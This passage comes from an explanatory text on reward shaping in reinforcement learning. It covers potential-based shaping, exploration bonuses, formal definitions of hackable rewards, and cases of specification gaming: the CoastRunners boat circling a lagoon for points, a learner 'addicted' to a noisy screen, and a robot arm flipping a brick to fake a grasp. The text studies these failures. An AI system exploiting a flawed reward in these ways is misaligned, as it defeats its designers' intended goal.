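Any potential function is safe, so the designer can choose one that makes the task easy to learn. Let V*(s) be the best expected return from state s. The proof showed that the best expected return in the shaped task is V*(s) − Φ(s). If the designer could set Φ equal to V*, the best expected return would be zero from every state.

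Klassen remarks that this would make learning easy. In the row of states, the best returns from the four states are 97, 98, 99 and 100, and the goal is worth 0 because no rewards follow it. With these numbers as potentials, a step to the right earns −1 + 1 = 0, a step to the left earns −1 − 1 = −2, and the step into the goal earns 100 − 100 = 0. The best action in every state earns 0 and any other action earns less, so the learner only has to look at the next reward to tell which action is right.

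A designer who knew V* exactly would have little need for a learner, so the practical advice is to use a rough estimate of it. Ng, Harada and Russell tested this approach in two grid worlds.

In the simpler one, the learner starts in one corner of a square grid and has to reach the opposite corner. It can try to move in any of four directions. A move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction. The learner loses 1 point per step, and rewards are not discounted. The random moves ensure that every policy eventually reaches the goal, so this task meets the condition that the row of states violates.

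A learner that heads for the goal can expect about 0.8 squares of progress per step from most of the grid. A goal d squares away, counting along rows and columns, should therefore take about d/0.8 steps, at a cost of 1 point each. This gives the potential

Φ₀(s) = −d/0.8

A square 16 steps from the goal, for example, has a potential of −20. Each square of progress earns 1.25 points of shaping reward, so an attempt to move towards the goal earns 0.8 × 1.25 − 1 = 0 points on average, and an attempt to move away earns −2. Without shaping, both attempts earn −1, and the learner can't tell them apart until it has learned something about the squares they lead to.

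The learning curves compared a learner without shaping, one with Φ₀, and one with half of Φ₀. The halved potential is a deliberately poor estimate of V*, but it still favors moving toward the goal, with an average reward of −0.5 for an attempt to approach it and −1.5 for an attempt to move away. Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, cite the 1999 experiments as evidence that shaping accelerated learning in practice.

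The second grid contained four numbered flags, which the learner had to collect in order before going to the goal. To make this a Markov decision process, the state has to include the number of flags collected so far, n, as well as the learner's position. The potential was

Φ₀(s) = −((5 − n − 0.5)/5) × t

where t is an estimate of the number of steps to the goal. The journey has five legs, four to the flags and one to the goal. After n flags, 5 − n legs remain, and the extra 0.5 allows for the learner being, on average, halfway along one of them.

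Suppose t is 40. The potential is then −36 at the start, −28 after the first flag, −20 after the second, and so on. The learner earns 8 points of shaping reward for each flag and nothing for moving around between flags. This is a reward for subgoals, like Matarić's, but the learner can't gain by collecting the same flag twice, because it would first have to lose the flag and 8 points with it. The experiment also tested a second potential, based on a more finely tuned estimate of the value function, and again compared both with no shaping.

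These tests are small, and the designers knew the layout of the task well enough to estimate V* with simple arithmetic. Such knowledge may be hard to get in the tasks that most need shaping. Still, the experiments show two ways to turn common sense into a potential, by distance and by subgoals, and neither can change the best policy.

### Safe potentials can still slow learning

The theorem does not address how fast a system learns, and a safe potential function can still make learning much slower. In his dissertation, Laud called the result powerful but noted that it "does not describe how shaping can accelerate learning".

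For example, the potentials in the row of states could be reversed, so that they run 9, 6, 3, 0 from left to right, with 0 at the goal. A step to the right then earns −1 − 3 = −4, and a step to the left earns −1 + 3 = +2. Walking straight to the goal returns 88 points and is still the best policy, but until a learner finds the goal, the rewards it receives favor going left. The theorem would still hold if the designer multiplied the potentials by 1,000, although each step to the right would then earn −3,001.

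*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) proposes taking the potentials from a language model. It repeats the warning that a bad potential can slow learning by an arbitrary amount and may direct exploration away from the useful parts of the task. Its pilot ran without shaping to save computing time, so it remained unknown whether the language model's potentials would speed up learning.

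Wiewiora explained these effects by comparing two Q-learning programs that keep their action values in a table. One receives potential-based shaping rewards and starts with values Q₀(s, a), while the other receives no shaping rewards and starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). He proved that if both go through the same experiences, they make the same corrections to their tables.

The proof takes a few lines. Suppose that up to some step, the unshaped program's values Q′ have always equalled Q + Φ. After a move from s to s′ with reward r, its error is

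r + γ max Q′(s′, a′) − Q′(s, a)

Replacing Q′ by Q + Φ gives

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

which is the error of the program that receives the shaping reward. Both programs correct their estimates by the same amount, so the difference between the tables is still Φ after the step, and after every later one.

In an example with the row's original potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, each program corrects its estimates by half the error. The shaped program's table starts with all zeros, and the unshaped program's table starts with the potentials. After a step right from the first state, both programs estimate that action's value as 1. After a step back from the second state, the shaped program estimates that action's value as −1.5, and the unshaped program estimates it as 1.5. The difference is 3, the potential of the second state.

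The two programs also behave alike if they choose actions by comparing the values within a state, because Φ(s) raises all of those values equally. Most common methods do this, including always taking the highest-valued action, usually taking it but occasionally picking at random, and choosing with probabilities that depend on the differences between values. Wiewiora concluded that in a task with a table of states, a designer could get the same effect by putting the potentials into the table at the start and leaving the rewards unchanged. The result extends to Sarsa and to versions with traces, such as the Sarsa(λ) method that Randløv and Alstrøm used.

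In these settings, a potential function is a first guess at the values of the states, and the agent gradually corrects it through experience, even if it is very bad. But an agent given a bonus for riding towards the goal collects it on every lap, and the bonus remains part of the return however much experience the agent gains.

The comparison also explains why the choice of potentials affects learning speed. Wiewiora draws on earlier work by Sven Koenig and Reid Simmons on tasks in which a learner has to find a goal. If the starting values are too low, an action the learner has tried looks better than those it hasn't, so it keeps repeating that action. The time it takes to first reach the goal can then grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If the starting values are too high, each action turns out worse than its starting value suggested, so the learner moves on to the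 others. In tasks without randomness, the time to find the goal then grows only polynomially. A designer who sets the potentials far too low can therefore make the search exponentially long without breaking any condition of the theorem.

Bahrpeyma cautions against extending the equivalence without qualification to neural networks, arbitrary learning rules, or methods that use the absolute size of the values. In a network, a correction for one state also changes the estimates for others, so there is no table in which to store the first guess. Wiewiora thought shaping might still be useful with continuous states, where a designer can't fill in a table, and left that case to future research.

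### The reward horizon

Laud and DeJong proposed that shaping speeds up learning by shortening the *reward horizon*, the number of decisions a learner has to make before it receives accurate feedback on the first of them. In the corridor with the charger, a robot at the far end has a reward horizon of five, because it needs at least five steps to tell a good move from a bad one. A well-chosen reward for each step towards the charger reduces the horizon to one.

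They formally define a task as having a reward horizon of H if it meets two conditions. In any state that the best policy visits, a learner could find the right first action by considering only the next H steps. The best choice over those steps must also beat the alternatives by enough, relative to the random variation in their returns, for a learner to identify it in a reasonable number of trials.

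Laud and DeJong then designed an algorithm that uses the horizon, H. In each new state, it tries every possible policy for the next H steps repeatedly, adopts the first action of the most successful one, and marks the state as known. It stops when enough episodes in a row have visited only known states. They proved a limit on the number of episodes this takes. The limit grows less than quadratically with the number of states that a near-optimal policy is likely to visit, and it doesn't depend on the total number of states in the task. But it grows exponentially with H. With four actions and no randomness, the algorithm has 4 action sequences to compare at a horizon of one, 1,024 at a horizon of five, and about a billion at a horizon of fifteen.

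Few practitioners would use such an algorithm, so Laud and DeJong also ran an experiment with ordinary Q-learning. A simulated two-legged walker had to cover as much distance as possible in a fixed time, about 30 actions per episode. They used a shaping function that had worked well in their 2002 study and varied only the delay. One version gave the shaping reward after every action. The others gave the average shaping reward at the end of every 5 or 15 actions. Each learning curve was the average of ten runs.

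| Shaping reward paid | Episodes until the walker averaged 11 metres |
|---|---|
| After every action | 1,400 |
| Every 5 actions | 2,700 |
| Every 15 actions | 4,500 |
| Never | 7,000 |

The design is good because the shaped versions used the same knowledge about walking and differed only in how they delivered it. Learning slowed steadily as the delay grew, but the effect was much weaker than the exponential growth in the proof, with a factor of five between the fastest and slowest versions. The proof concerns a different algorithm, so the experiment supports the general idea more than the formula.

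The intervals also measure the reward horizon only if the shaping function gives accurate feedback. Laud and DeJong inferred that accuracy from the function's success, which is close to assuming what they wanted to show. Averaging over 15 actions both delays and blurs the feedback, since a good step and a bad one in the same interval share one reward.

A learner with a short horizon can still learn the wrong thing. Laud gives the example of a designer who picks an action at random and attaches a very large reward to it. The learner gets immediate, unambiguous feedback and quickly learns a useless behaviour. Shaping succeeds in his sense only if the choice that looks best over a few steps is also nearly the best in the original task.

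Laud showed that one shaping term always meets both requirements, preserving the best policy and reducing the reward horizon to one. He called it *opportunity value*. It is the potential-based term with V* as its potential, which the 1999 experiments had suggested. He acknowledged that it is impractical, because someone who knows V* and the transition probabilities can compute the best policy without learning. He suggested instead estimating the values of a few important states and using those states as subgoals, leaving the learner to work out how to get from one to the next.

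## Where the guarantee stops: endings, changing terms and exploration bonuses

The 1999 theorem covers a single learner and a potential that never changes, and it barely addresses how episodes end. Many training runs fall outside these conditions because episodes stop in different places, designers revise the potential during training, several learners train at once, or exploration bonuses depend on everything the learner has seen so far. Later work extended the guarantee to some of these cases and showed that it fails in others.

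### Why the last state needs a potential of zero

Over T steps, potential-based shaping adds γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) to the return. In an episode that ends, the first term doesn't vanish, and the learner's actions affect its size.

Suppose a task has two endings, A worth 10 points and B worth 8, with no discounting. The designer gives A a potential of 0 and B a potential of 5. With shaping, A scores 10 and B scores 13, minus a starting potential that is the same for both, so the learner now does best by going to B, the worse ending. If both endings have a potential of 0, A again leads by 2 points.

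*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives a more extreme example. One ending is worth nothing and has a potential of 1,000, while the other is worth 100 and has a potential of 10. The learner prefers the worthless ending at any discount factor above 10/99, or about 0.1. Grześ had earlier proposed setting the shaping reward for the final step to zero, but the same problem then arises one step earlier. If the state before A has a potential of 0 and the state before B has a potential of 5, the learner keeps those 5 points and the scores are again 10 and 13. If the ending itself has a potential of zero instead, the learner loses those 5 points on the final step into B.

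The rule also applies to time limits. If a designer stops every episode after 1,000 steps, the state the learner is in at that moment is an ending and needs a potential of zero for that step. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it and continue.

The goal in Klassen's row of four states had a potential of 9, which broke this rule but did no harm. Every route that finished ended at that goal, so each gained the same amount. Grześ showed that without discounting, endings can safely have any potential as long as it is the same for all of them. With discounting, a shared positive potential is worth more the sooner the learner finishes, so a poor ending nearby could look better than a good one farther away.

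The leftover potential can also be useful. R-max, an algorithm that builds a model of its task, treats every state it hasn't tried often enough as if it led to the highest possible return. When it plans a route, the plan stops at the first such unknown state, which acts as an ending. Grześ showed that the potentials of the known states cancel out, so only those of unknown states can affect where R-max explores. If the unknown states' potentials are all zero, even an excellent potential function has no effect. If they are zero or higher, they can direct the search towards promising states without making R-max less optimistic about the unknown. Earlier work had required every potential to be at least as high as the true value of its state, a condition that Grześ traced to a mistaken extra term in a derivation.

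### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to improve the potential function as training goes on, for example by using the learner's own latest estimates. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, describe how Devlin and Kudenko extended the theorem to this case in 2012. Their potential depends on the time t as well as the state:

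F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t is the time at which the learner arrived in s, and t′ the time at which it arrives in s′. Suppose there is no discounting and a state has a potential of 5 when the learner enters it. If the designer raises the potential to 8 before the learner leaves, the shaping reward for leaving must still subtract only 5. Subtracting 8 would leave the learner 3 points short, and the shaping rewards along the route would no longer cancel. As long as the amount subtracted on leaving a state matches the amount added on entering it, the best policies stay the same however the potential changes. Grześ's rule for endings also fits this form, with a potential that drops to zero when the episode ends.

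Wiewiora's equivalence doesn't hold for potentials that change during training, because a table filled in before training can't contain later changes. Many modern training methods also keep a replay buffer, a store of past steps that the learner trains on repeatedly. If the shaping reward for one stored step comes from an old potential and the reward for the next step comes from a new one, the two may not cancel. Bahrpeyma lists replay buffers and reward rescaling among the features of current systems for which designers have to check the guarantee again.

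### Turning any advice into a potential

An expert's advice is often about actions, such as "brake before this bend", and may not translate into a number for each state. Wiewiora and colleagues had already allowed potentials that depend on the action, Φ(s, a). However, shaping with these potentials lowers the value of each action by a different amount, so a different action may look best. To choose correctly, the learner has to add Φ(s, a) back to its estimates before comparing them.

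In 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to convert any advice into such a potential. Let A(s, a) be the reward the expert would like to give for action a in state s. The learner keeps a second table, Φ, and trains it like a table of action values, but with −A as the reward. Once this table has settled, it satisfies, on average,

Φ(s, a) = −A(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

which rearranges to

γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = A(s, a)

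The left-hand side has the form of a potential-based term, and the right-hand side is the expert's advice. The scheme therefore seemed to make any added reward safe, although the 1999 theorem had shown that only one family of rewards is safe in every task.

Behboudian and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found that the scheme left out a necessary correction. The learner must add back the current Φ when it compares actions. The scheme skipped this step because Φ started at zero, but Φ is no longer zero once the table has taken in the advice. Without the correction, the learner ends up training on R + A, which is ordinary unsafe shaping. In the corridor, advice worth 0.3 for each step to the right would again make it best to shuttle next to the charger.

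Their fix, policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), does not change the reward. The learner estimates action values from the base reward only and keeps the value of the advice in a separate table. To choose an action, it multiplies the advice value by a weight and adds the result to the action value. The weight starts at 1 and falls by a fixed amount each episode until it reaches 0. If it falls by 0.001 per episode, the advice has no influence after 1,000 episodes.

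Forbes and colleagues object that PIES is safe only because it removes the advice for part of the training. The designer has to keep the advice long enough to help, then leave the learner enough time to unlearn any bad habits. If the learner has never reached the goal by the time the weight on the advice falls to zero, it has only the sparse reward to learn from.

### Several learners at once

When several programs learn together, the best policy for each depends on what the others do, as it did for Matarić's robots in their crowded pen. Game theorists therefore look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies, one per player, in which no player can do better by changing only its own. A shaping term is safe here only if the game has exactly the same equilibria with it as without it.

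Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved that potential-based shaping doesn't change a game's equilibria. Each player can have its own potential function, and the players' interests may conflict or coincide. The proof follows the one for a single learner. Shaping lowers player i's value for every combination of actions in state s by Φᵢ(s), so a change of policy that didn't benefit the player before still doesn't. They also proved that if a player's term isn't potential-based, shaping changes the equilibria in some game. Devlin and Kudenko had independently proved the first result.

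Lu and colleagues set the potential of every final state to zero. Grześ showed why this matters with a two-player game devised by Craig Boutilier. Player 1 first chooses between a gamble and a safe route that gives both players 9 points. In the gamble, the players each pick one of two actions at the same time. They get 10 points each if the actions match and lose 10 each if they don't.

Without shaping, some of the game's equilibria lead to the 10 points and others to the safe 9. If player 2 picks at random, for example, the gamble is worth 0 on average, so player 1 does better with the safe route. No equilibrium leads to the loss of 10, because player 1 could always avoid it. If the designer gives the losing end state a potential of 30 and every other state 0, then without discounting a mismatch is worth −10 + 30 = 20 points, and the players do best by deliberately failing to coordinate.

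Even with correct endings, the theorem guarantees only that shaping preserves the set of equilibria. It doesn't determine which equilibrium the players will reach, which may matter more to the designer. A pair that settles for 9 points when 10 were available is still at an equilibrium of the original game, and a potential function could make that outcome more or less likely.

### Bonuses for exploring

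In the tasks where rewards are sparsest, a designer may not know enough to write a useful potential. The designer can instead reward the learner for anything new, in the hope that it will find the goal along the way. Researchers call this *intrinsic motivation*, and the added reward an exploration bonus. The bonus is a shaping term F like any other. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an introduction to the field, classes it as one and warns that it may change the best policy.

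Count-based bonuses depend on how often the learner has visited a state. In a common version, the bonus is 1 divided by the square root of the number of visits, so the first visit earns 1 point, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. In a video game, almost every screen differs slightly from all the others, so a plain count would stay at one. Researchers instead use "pseudo-counts", which a model estimates from how much a screen resembles earlier ones.

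Prediction-error bonuses measure novelty with a second network, which the learner trains to predict what will happen next. The bonus is the size of that network's error. The error is small in familiar parts of the task and large in new ones, so the learner has a reason to go there.

This works only if the errors shrink with experience. Yuri Burda and colleagues put a screen of random images in a learner's environment. The next image is always unpredictable, so the error never falls and the screen keeps producing reward. Forbes and colleagues write that the learner became "addicted" to watching it. If the screen yields a bonus of 0.1 per step and the discount factor is 0.99, watching it forever is worth 10 points, which can exceed the reward for reaching a goal.

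Like the circling bicycle, the noisy screen lets the learner collect an added reward repeatedly without getting closer to the goal. The designer of the bicycle's reward could have seen the loop by drawing it, but a prediction-error bonus can create a loop anywhere the environment contains something random, and the designer may not know where that is.

Random network distillation, or RND, avoids much of this problem by changing what the second network has to predict. A fixed network with random weights turns each screen into a list of numbers, and the second network learns to reproduce them. These numbers depend only on the current screen, so the second network doesn't have to guess a random next event. Even so, Burda and colleagues saw a side effect in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game full of traps in which a player has to do a lot before scoring. Once the learner had run out of new things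 that were easy to find, it started taking risks, a habit they called "dancing with skulls". The learner rarely experiences near misses, so they stay novel for longer than safe corridors.

Most exploration bonuses may seem harmless in the long run because novelty wears off. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes this fading a design requirement. A bonus should reflect only the uncertainty that more experience can remove, and fall to zero once the learner understands its environment. A plain count-based bonus does fade, but slowly.

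However, some widely used bonuses reset every episode. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) examines two of them, E3B and NovelD. In simple navigation tasks, E3B works roughly like a count of the learner's visits to each position during the current episode. A learner that has known the way to the goal for a million episodes can therefore still collect bonuses by visiting other rooms first. Neither bonus is potential-based, so both may change the best policy. Designers accept this because episodic bonuses do well in tasks whose layout changes every episode, which forces the learner to explore each time.

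### Making a bonus pay for itself

The simplest repair is to make the bonus smaller until the bad behaviour disappears. Chen and colleagues automated this in 2022 with a method that raises the bonus when exploration is needed and lowers it when it isn't. But a smaller bonus encourages less exploration, and neither approach guarantees that the best policy stays the same.

Forbes and colleagues looked for a conversion that would come with a guarantee. The 1999 theorem doesn't apply directly, because a novelty bonus depends on the whole history of training and not only on the current step. They started from the observation that any series of bonuses can be written as differences of a potential. Let U_t be the discounted sum of the bonuses from step t onwards. Then U_t = F_t + γU_{t+1}, so

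F_t = γ(−U_{t+1}) − (−U_t)

This has the right form, with −U as the potential, but the form alone doesn't guarantee that the best policies stay the same, because U_t depends on what the learner does next. In an episode that ends at step N, the discounted shaping rewards from step t onward add up to γᴺ⁻ᵗΦ_N − Φ_t. Forbes and colleagues proved that shaping leaves the best policies unchanged if the expected value of this sum doesn't depend on the action taken at step t.

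Their method, potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), meets this condition by taking back all the bonuses on the last step of the episode. At any earlier step, the future bonuses and the part of the final deduction that cancels them add up to zero. The rest of the deduction cancels bonuses the learner has already collected, and no later action can change that. The method works for any bonus that doesn't depend on the learner's future actions. In two small test environments, a grid with a locked door and a walk along a cliff, it kept the learner from settling on a poor policy and in some cases sped up training.

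Discounting makes the final deduction large. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 on the first step of a 100-step episode requires a deduction of about 2.7 on the last step. In a 1,000-step episode, the deduction is about 23,000. A second version of PBIM subtracts the average bonus at every step, which leaves less to deduct at the end.

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), a follow-up paper, generalised the idea as generalized reward matching (GRM). The designer can deduct each bonus at any later time, or in instalments, as long as it is deducted exactly once in total and never in advance. After a delay of ten steps, the deduction for a bonus of 1 is only about 1.11. With no delay, the bonus is cancelled immediately and the learner trains on the base reward. The paper also proves that GRM includes every potential-based term that preserves the best policies.

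In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested PBIM, GRM and PIES on a harder problem, *Montezuma's Revenge*, and none of them did better than ordinary RND, which has no guarantee. The game has long episodes, and learners need an exploration bonus to find any reward at all consistently. The size of the deductions may partly explain the result, but Forbes and colleagues put more weight on the fact that PBIM and GRM make the total bonus the same whatever action the learner takes, while PIES eventually removes it.

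Their alternative, ADOPS, lets the total bonus depend on the action and intervenes only when the bonus would change which action is best. Suppose the best action in some state has a base value of 10 and another action has a base value of 8. If the expected bonuses from then on are 1 for the first action and 5 for the second, the totals are 11 and 13, and the worse action looks better. ADOPS cuts the second bonus to just under 3, which brings the second total to just under 11. If the second bonus had been 2, the totals would have been 11 and 10, and ADOPS would have left the bonus unchanged.

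In the corridor, we could check by hand that a bonus of 0.1 was harmless and one of 0.3 was not. ADOPS makes a similar check at every step of training. This is consistent with the 1999 result that only potential-based terms are safe in every task, because ADOPS adjusts the bonus to the values of the task at hand. But the proof for ADOPS assumes that those values are correct, and a learner in training has only estimates. The estimates are likely to be worst early on, when the learner most needs the bonus. Forbes and colleagues reported that ADOPS did better than plain RND in *Montezuma's Revenge*, but the result may not hold in other games.

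### Which changes to a reward keep the best policy

If a designer knows how the task works, potential-based terms aren't the only safe ones. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which changes keep the set of optimal policies in a given task. A new reward R₂ has the same optimal policies as R₁ if and only if the designer can assign a number Ψ(s) to each state such that

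E[ R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′) ] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every action, with equality exactly for the actions that are optimal under R₁. Here Ψ plays the part of the best expected return under the new reward. The optimal actions must achieve it, and all others must fall short, by any amount.

This leaves the designer a lot of freedom. In the corridor, the designer could set Ψ to zero everywhere, give 0 for each step to the right and −1 for each step to the left, and drop the reward for the charger. The penalty for stepping left could also be 1,000, or differ from cell to cell. But the designer has to know already that stepping right is correct, which is what the robot was supposed to find out.

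The freedom also depends on how the learner chooses its actions. Some learners take the best action most often but sometimes take a worse one, with a probability that depends on how much worse it is. Changing a penalty from 1 to 1,000 changes that probability. For two standard learners of this kind, Skalse and colleagues proved that only two sorts of change to the reward leave behaviour exactly the same. One is potential-based shaping. The other moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward, such as adding 5 points to one outcome of a coin toss and subtracting 5 from the other. Even doubling every reward changes how these learners behave, although it doesn't change which policy is best.

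### When a reward can't be hacked

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) formally defined when training on an imperfect reward can make behaviour worse. They compare a true reward with a *proxy*, the reward the system is trained on. The pair is *hackable* if some policy has a higher expected return than another under the proxy but a lower one under the true reward. Otherwise the pair is *unhackable*, and a learner that improves its proxy return can never lower its true return.

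Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point under the true reward. If the proxy gives 1 point for the attic and nothing for the other rooms, the pair is hackable, because cleaning only the attic gets a higher proxy score than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, but half the true reward. If the proxy gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, the pair is unhackable, because any set of rooms with a higher proxy score than another has at least as high a true reward.

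The second result holds only if the robot either always cleans a room or never does. Suppose it can also clean a room with some probability. One policy cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else, so its return is 0.5 under both rewards. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 40% of the time, for a proxy return of 0.4 and a true return of 1.4. The proxy therefore ranks the first policy higher, even though its true return is much lower.

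Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in every task with finitely many states and actions. A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of the rewards for each action in each state, where each weight is the expected (discounted) number of times the policy takes that action there. We can picture each policy as a point with these weights as its coordinates, and a reward function as a slope across the space. Policies that may choose at random fill a solid region of this space. If two reward functions slope in different directions, a learner at any point inside the region can take a small step that raises its return under one and lowers it under the other.

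There are two exceptions. One of the rewards may give every policy the same return, so it can't reverse the other's ranking, but it is also useless for training. Or the two rewards may rank all policies identically. The paper's abstract mentions only the first exception, stating that two rewards can be unhackable only "if one of them is constant", but the theorem allows both.

The second exception reconciles this result with the 1999 theorem. Potential-based shaping with zero potentials at the endings changes every policy's return by the same amount, so R and R + F rank all policies identically and the pair is unhackable. Other shaping terms may keep the best policy but reverse the order of worse ones, as the harmless bonus of 0.1 in the corridor does. The table gives the returns for a robot that starts next to the charger, with γ = 0.9.

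| Policy | Base reward | With a bonus of 0.1 for steps right |
|---|---|---|
| Step into the charger | 1 | 1.1 |
| Step in with probability 10%, otherwise walk to the far wall and stay there | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| Step back and forth forever | 0 | 0.47 |

Stepping into the charger is best in both columns, so the bonus is harmless if the robot finds the best policy. But a robot that moves from the second policy to the third improves its shaped return and gives up its only chance of reaching the charger. If learning stops there, as it seems to have done with the bicycle, the robot never reaches its goal even though the best policy hasn't changed.

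This kind of harm is hard to rule out. Skalse and colleagues proved that it doesn't help to consider only policies that are nearly optimal, or only those that rarely act at random, because both groups still fill a solid region of the space of possible policies. With a finite list of policies, useful unhackable pairs of reward functions always exist if at least two of the policies behave differently. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a list of only two, the best policy for its repaired reward and a fixed reference policy. It proves that the repaired and true rewards are unhackable on that list, so training to the optimum won't leave the system worse than the reference, but the proof doesn't cover the policies in between.

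Skalse and colleagues called their definition "arguably too strict". It counts a pair of reward functions as hackable even if the only policies they rank in opposite order are ones no learner would ever find. They point out that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, so it hardly matters that the dishwashing reward would undervalue this. A more useful measure would account for how likely training is to reach each policy, which they left to future work.

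Potential-based shaping also does not correct a faulty base reward. It preserves the ranking of policies, so for the robot with the faulty contact sensor, bumping the wall would still rank above walking to the charger if the wall was closer.

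## Shaped rewards in a boat race, brick stacking and Dota 2

In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network replaces the table of action values. Researchers used it from 2013 to train programs on Atari video games, and then on other tasks with far too many states to list. We could check an added reward by hand in the corridor, but nobody can do that in tasks this large. In 2016 and 2017, a racing boat and a robot arm learned to collect reward without doing what their designers wanted. Yet in 2019, a program trained on a much larger set of unsafe rewards beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2.

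### The boat that circled in a lagoon

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes a program the company had trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people think the aim of the game is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game doesn't directly reward progress around the course, and players score by hitting targets along the route. OpenAI included the game in an internal benchmark and used the score as the reward, assuming that a player with a high score would also finish the race.

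The program found an isolated lagoon where it could steer the boat in a large circle and repeatedly hit the same three targets, timing each lap to reach them just as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. The program still scored 20% more than human players on average and, according to OpenAI, more than any boat could score by completing the course normally.

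If that is right, the boat circled for a different reason than the bicycle. The bicycle program would have earned more by riding towards the goal first, so a better learning method might have straightened its path. In CoastRunners, circling earned more than finishing, so a better learning method would only have learned to circle in the lagoon sooner.

Researchers disagree on whether this was shaping. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, an article from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, call the points for targets a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it wasn't potential-based. *Defining and characterizing reward gaming*, another version of Skalse and colleagues' paper defining hackable rewards, instead uses the boat as an example of what can go wrong when a system optimises a proxy.

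The score in this training run is better understood as a proxy for the task than as a shaping reward. The program received points for targets and nothing for finishing, so removing the target points would leave no reward. The score was the base reward, with nothing added by OpenAI, and it didn't match the task. The game's makers had chosen the points, presumably for human players who would want to finish a race anyway.

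If OpenAI had added a reward for finishing, the targets would have become a shaping term in the strict sense, but an unsafe one. If the boat earns 100 points from targets in a normal race and 120 by circling in the lagoon for the same time, a reward of 21 is enough to make finishing score higher, provided the game stops when a normal race would have ended. If the boat can keep circling for ten times as long, it earns 1,200 points, and the reward for finishing has to exceed 1,100.

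OpenAI suggested several remedies but reported no tests of them. A program could learn from demonstrations by people, nearly all of whom would try to finish the course. People could also give feedback on the program's episodes, and a very small amount might have stopped the circling. Or a program could train on many racing games and infer what a racing game usually rewards. OpenAI also warned that a reward inferred this way could be wrong. If a neural network computes it, some situations might earn a high reward without matching any reasonable goal.

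### The arm that flipped the brick

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The arm had six joints and three fingers, and the program set the speed of all nine at every step. An episode lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. The base reward was 1 for every step with the bricks stacked and 0 otherwise. This reward was very sparse because random movements almost never lead to a grasp followed by a stack.

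Popov and colleagues therefore wrote what they called a composite reward, which rises as the arm completes each part of the task.

| Part of the task | What the reward depends on | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching the first brick | Distance from the fingertips' meeting point to the brick | 0 to 0.125 |
| Reaching the first brick | The meeting point is inside a box around the brick | 0.125 |
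| Grasping | The brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Approaching the second brick | Distance from the held brick to the place where it belongs | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Stacking | The bricks are stacked | 1 |

They compared four versions of the reward, training ten programs on each. They then repeated the comparison, but started some episodes with the first brick already in the gripper.

| Reward | Both bricks start on the table | Some episodes start with a brick in the gripper |
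|---|---|---|
| Stacking only | No progress | No progress |
| Grasping and stacking | Learns to grasp, very slowly | Some programs learn the full task |
| Reaching, grasping and stacking | Learns to grasp much sooner, but not to stack | Better than from the table alone |
| All five parts | Learns the full task | Learns it faster and more reliably |

Shaping was necessary here, at least with these starting positions. But Popov and colleagues warned that a shaping reward usually changes the solution of the problem and that a small mistake can make learning fail completely. They reported three such failures from their own design work. In one, the rewards for reaching and grasping taught the arm a grip unsuitable for stacking. In another, the arm didn't stack the bricks because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began.

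An example shows how the second failure might arise. Suppose 50 steps remain, and the arm goes 10 steps without reward between letting go of the brick and completing the stack. Holding the brick until the end earns 50 × 0.25 = 12.5 points. A successful stack earns 40 points, and a failed one earns nothing. A program that succeeds less than about 31% of the time therefore earns more on average by holding on, even though stacking is the best policy for a skilled arm. A potential-based term would have removed this incentive to keep holding, because it would reward the grasp once instead of at every step.

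In the third failure, which became the famous one, the arm flipped the brick over because the program calculated the grasping reward with what Popov and colleagues called "the wrong reference point on the brick". Krakovna and colleagues explain that the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face. Lifting the brick raises that face, but so does turning the brick upside down, which is much easier.

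Krakovna and colleagues present the flipped brick as an example of how hard it is to specify a final outcome. They note that a complete description of stacking would also require the brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick. In Popov and colleagues' account, however, the mistake was in the shaping reward for grasping. The stacking reward was not at fault, because a flipped brick lying on the table earns nothing for stacking.

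This fault also differs from the one in the bicycle's reward because the arm didn't need to repeat a movement. A single flip put the brick into a state that the program wrongly counted as a grasp. The obvious repair was to correct the measurement, and in the published reward the brick has to be at a height it can reach only if the arm is holding it.

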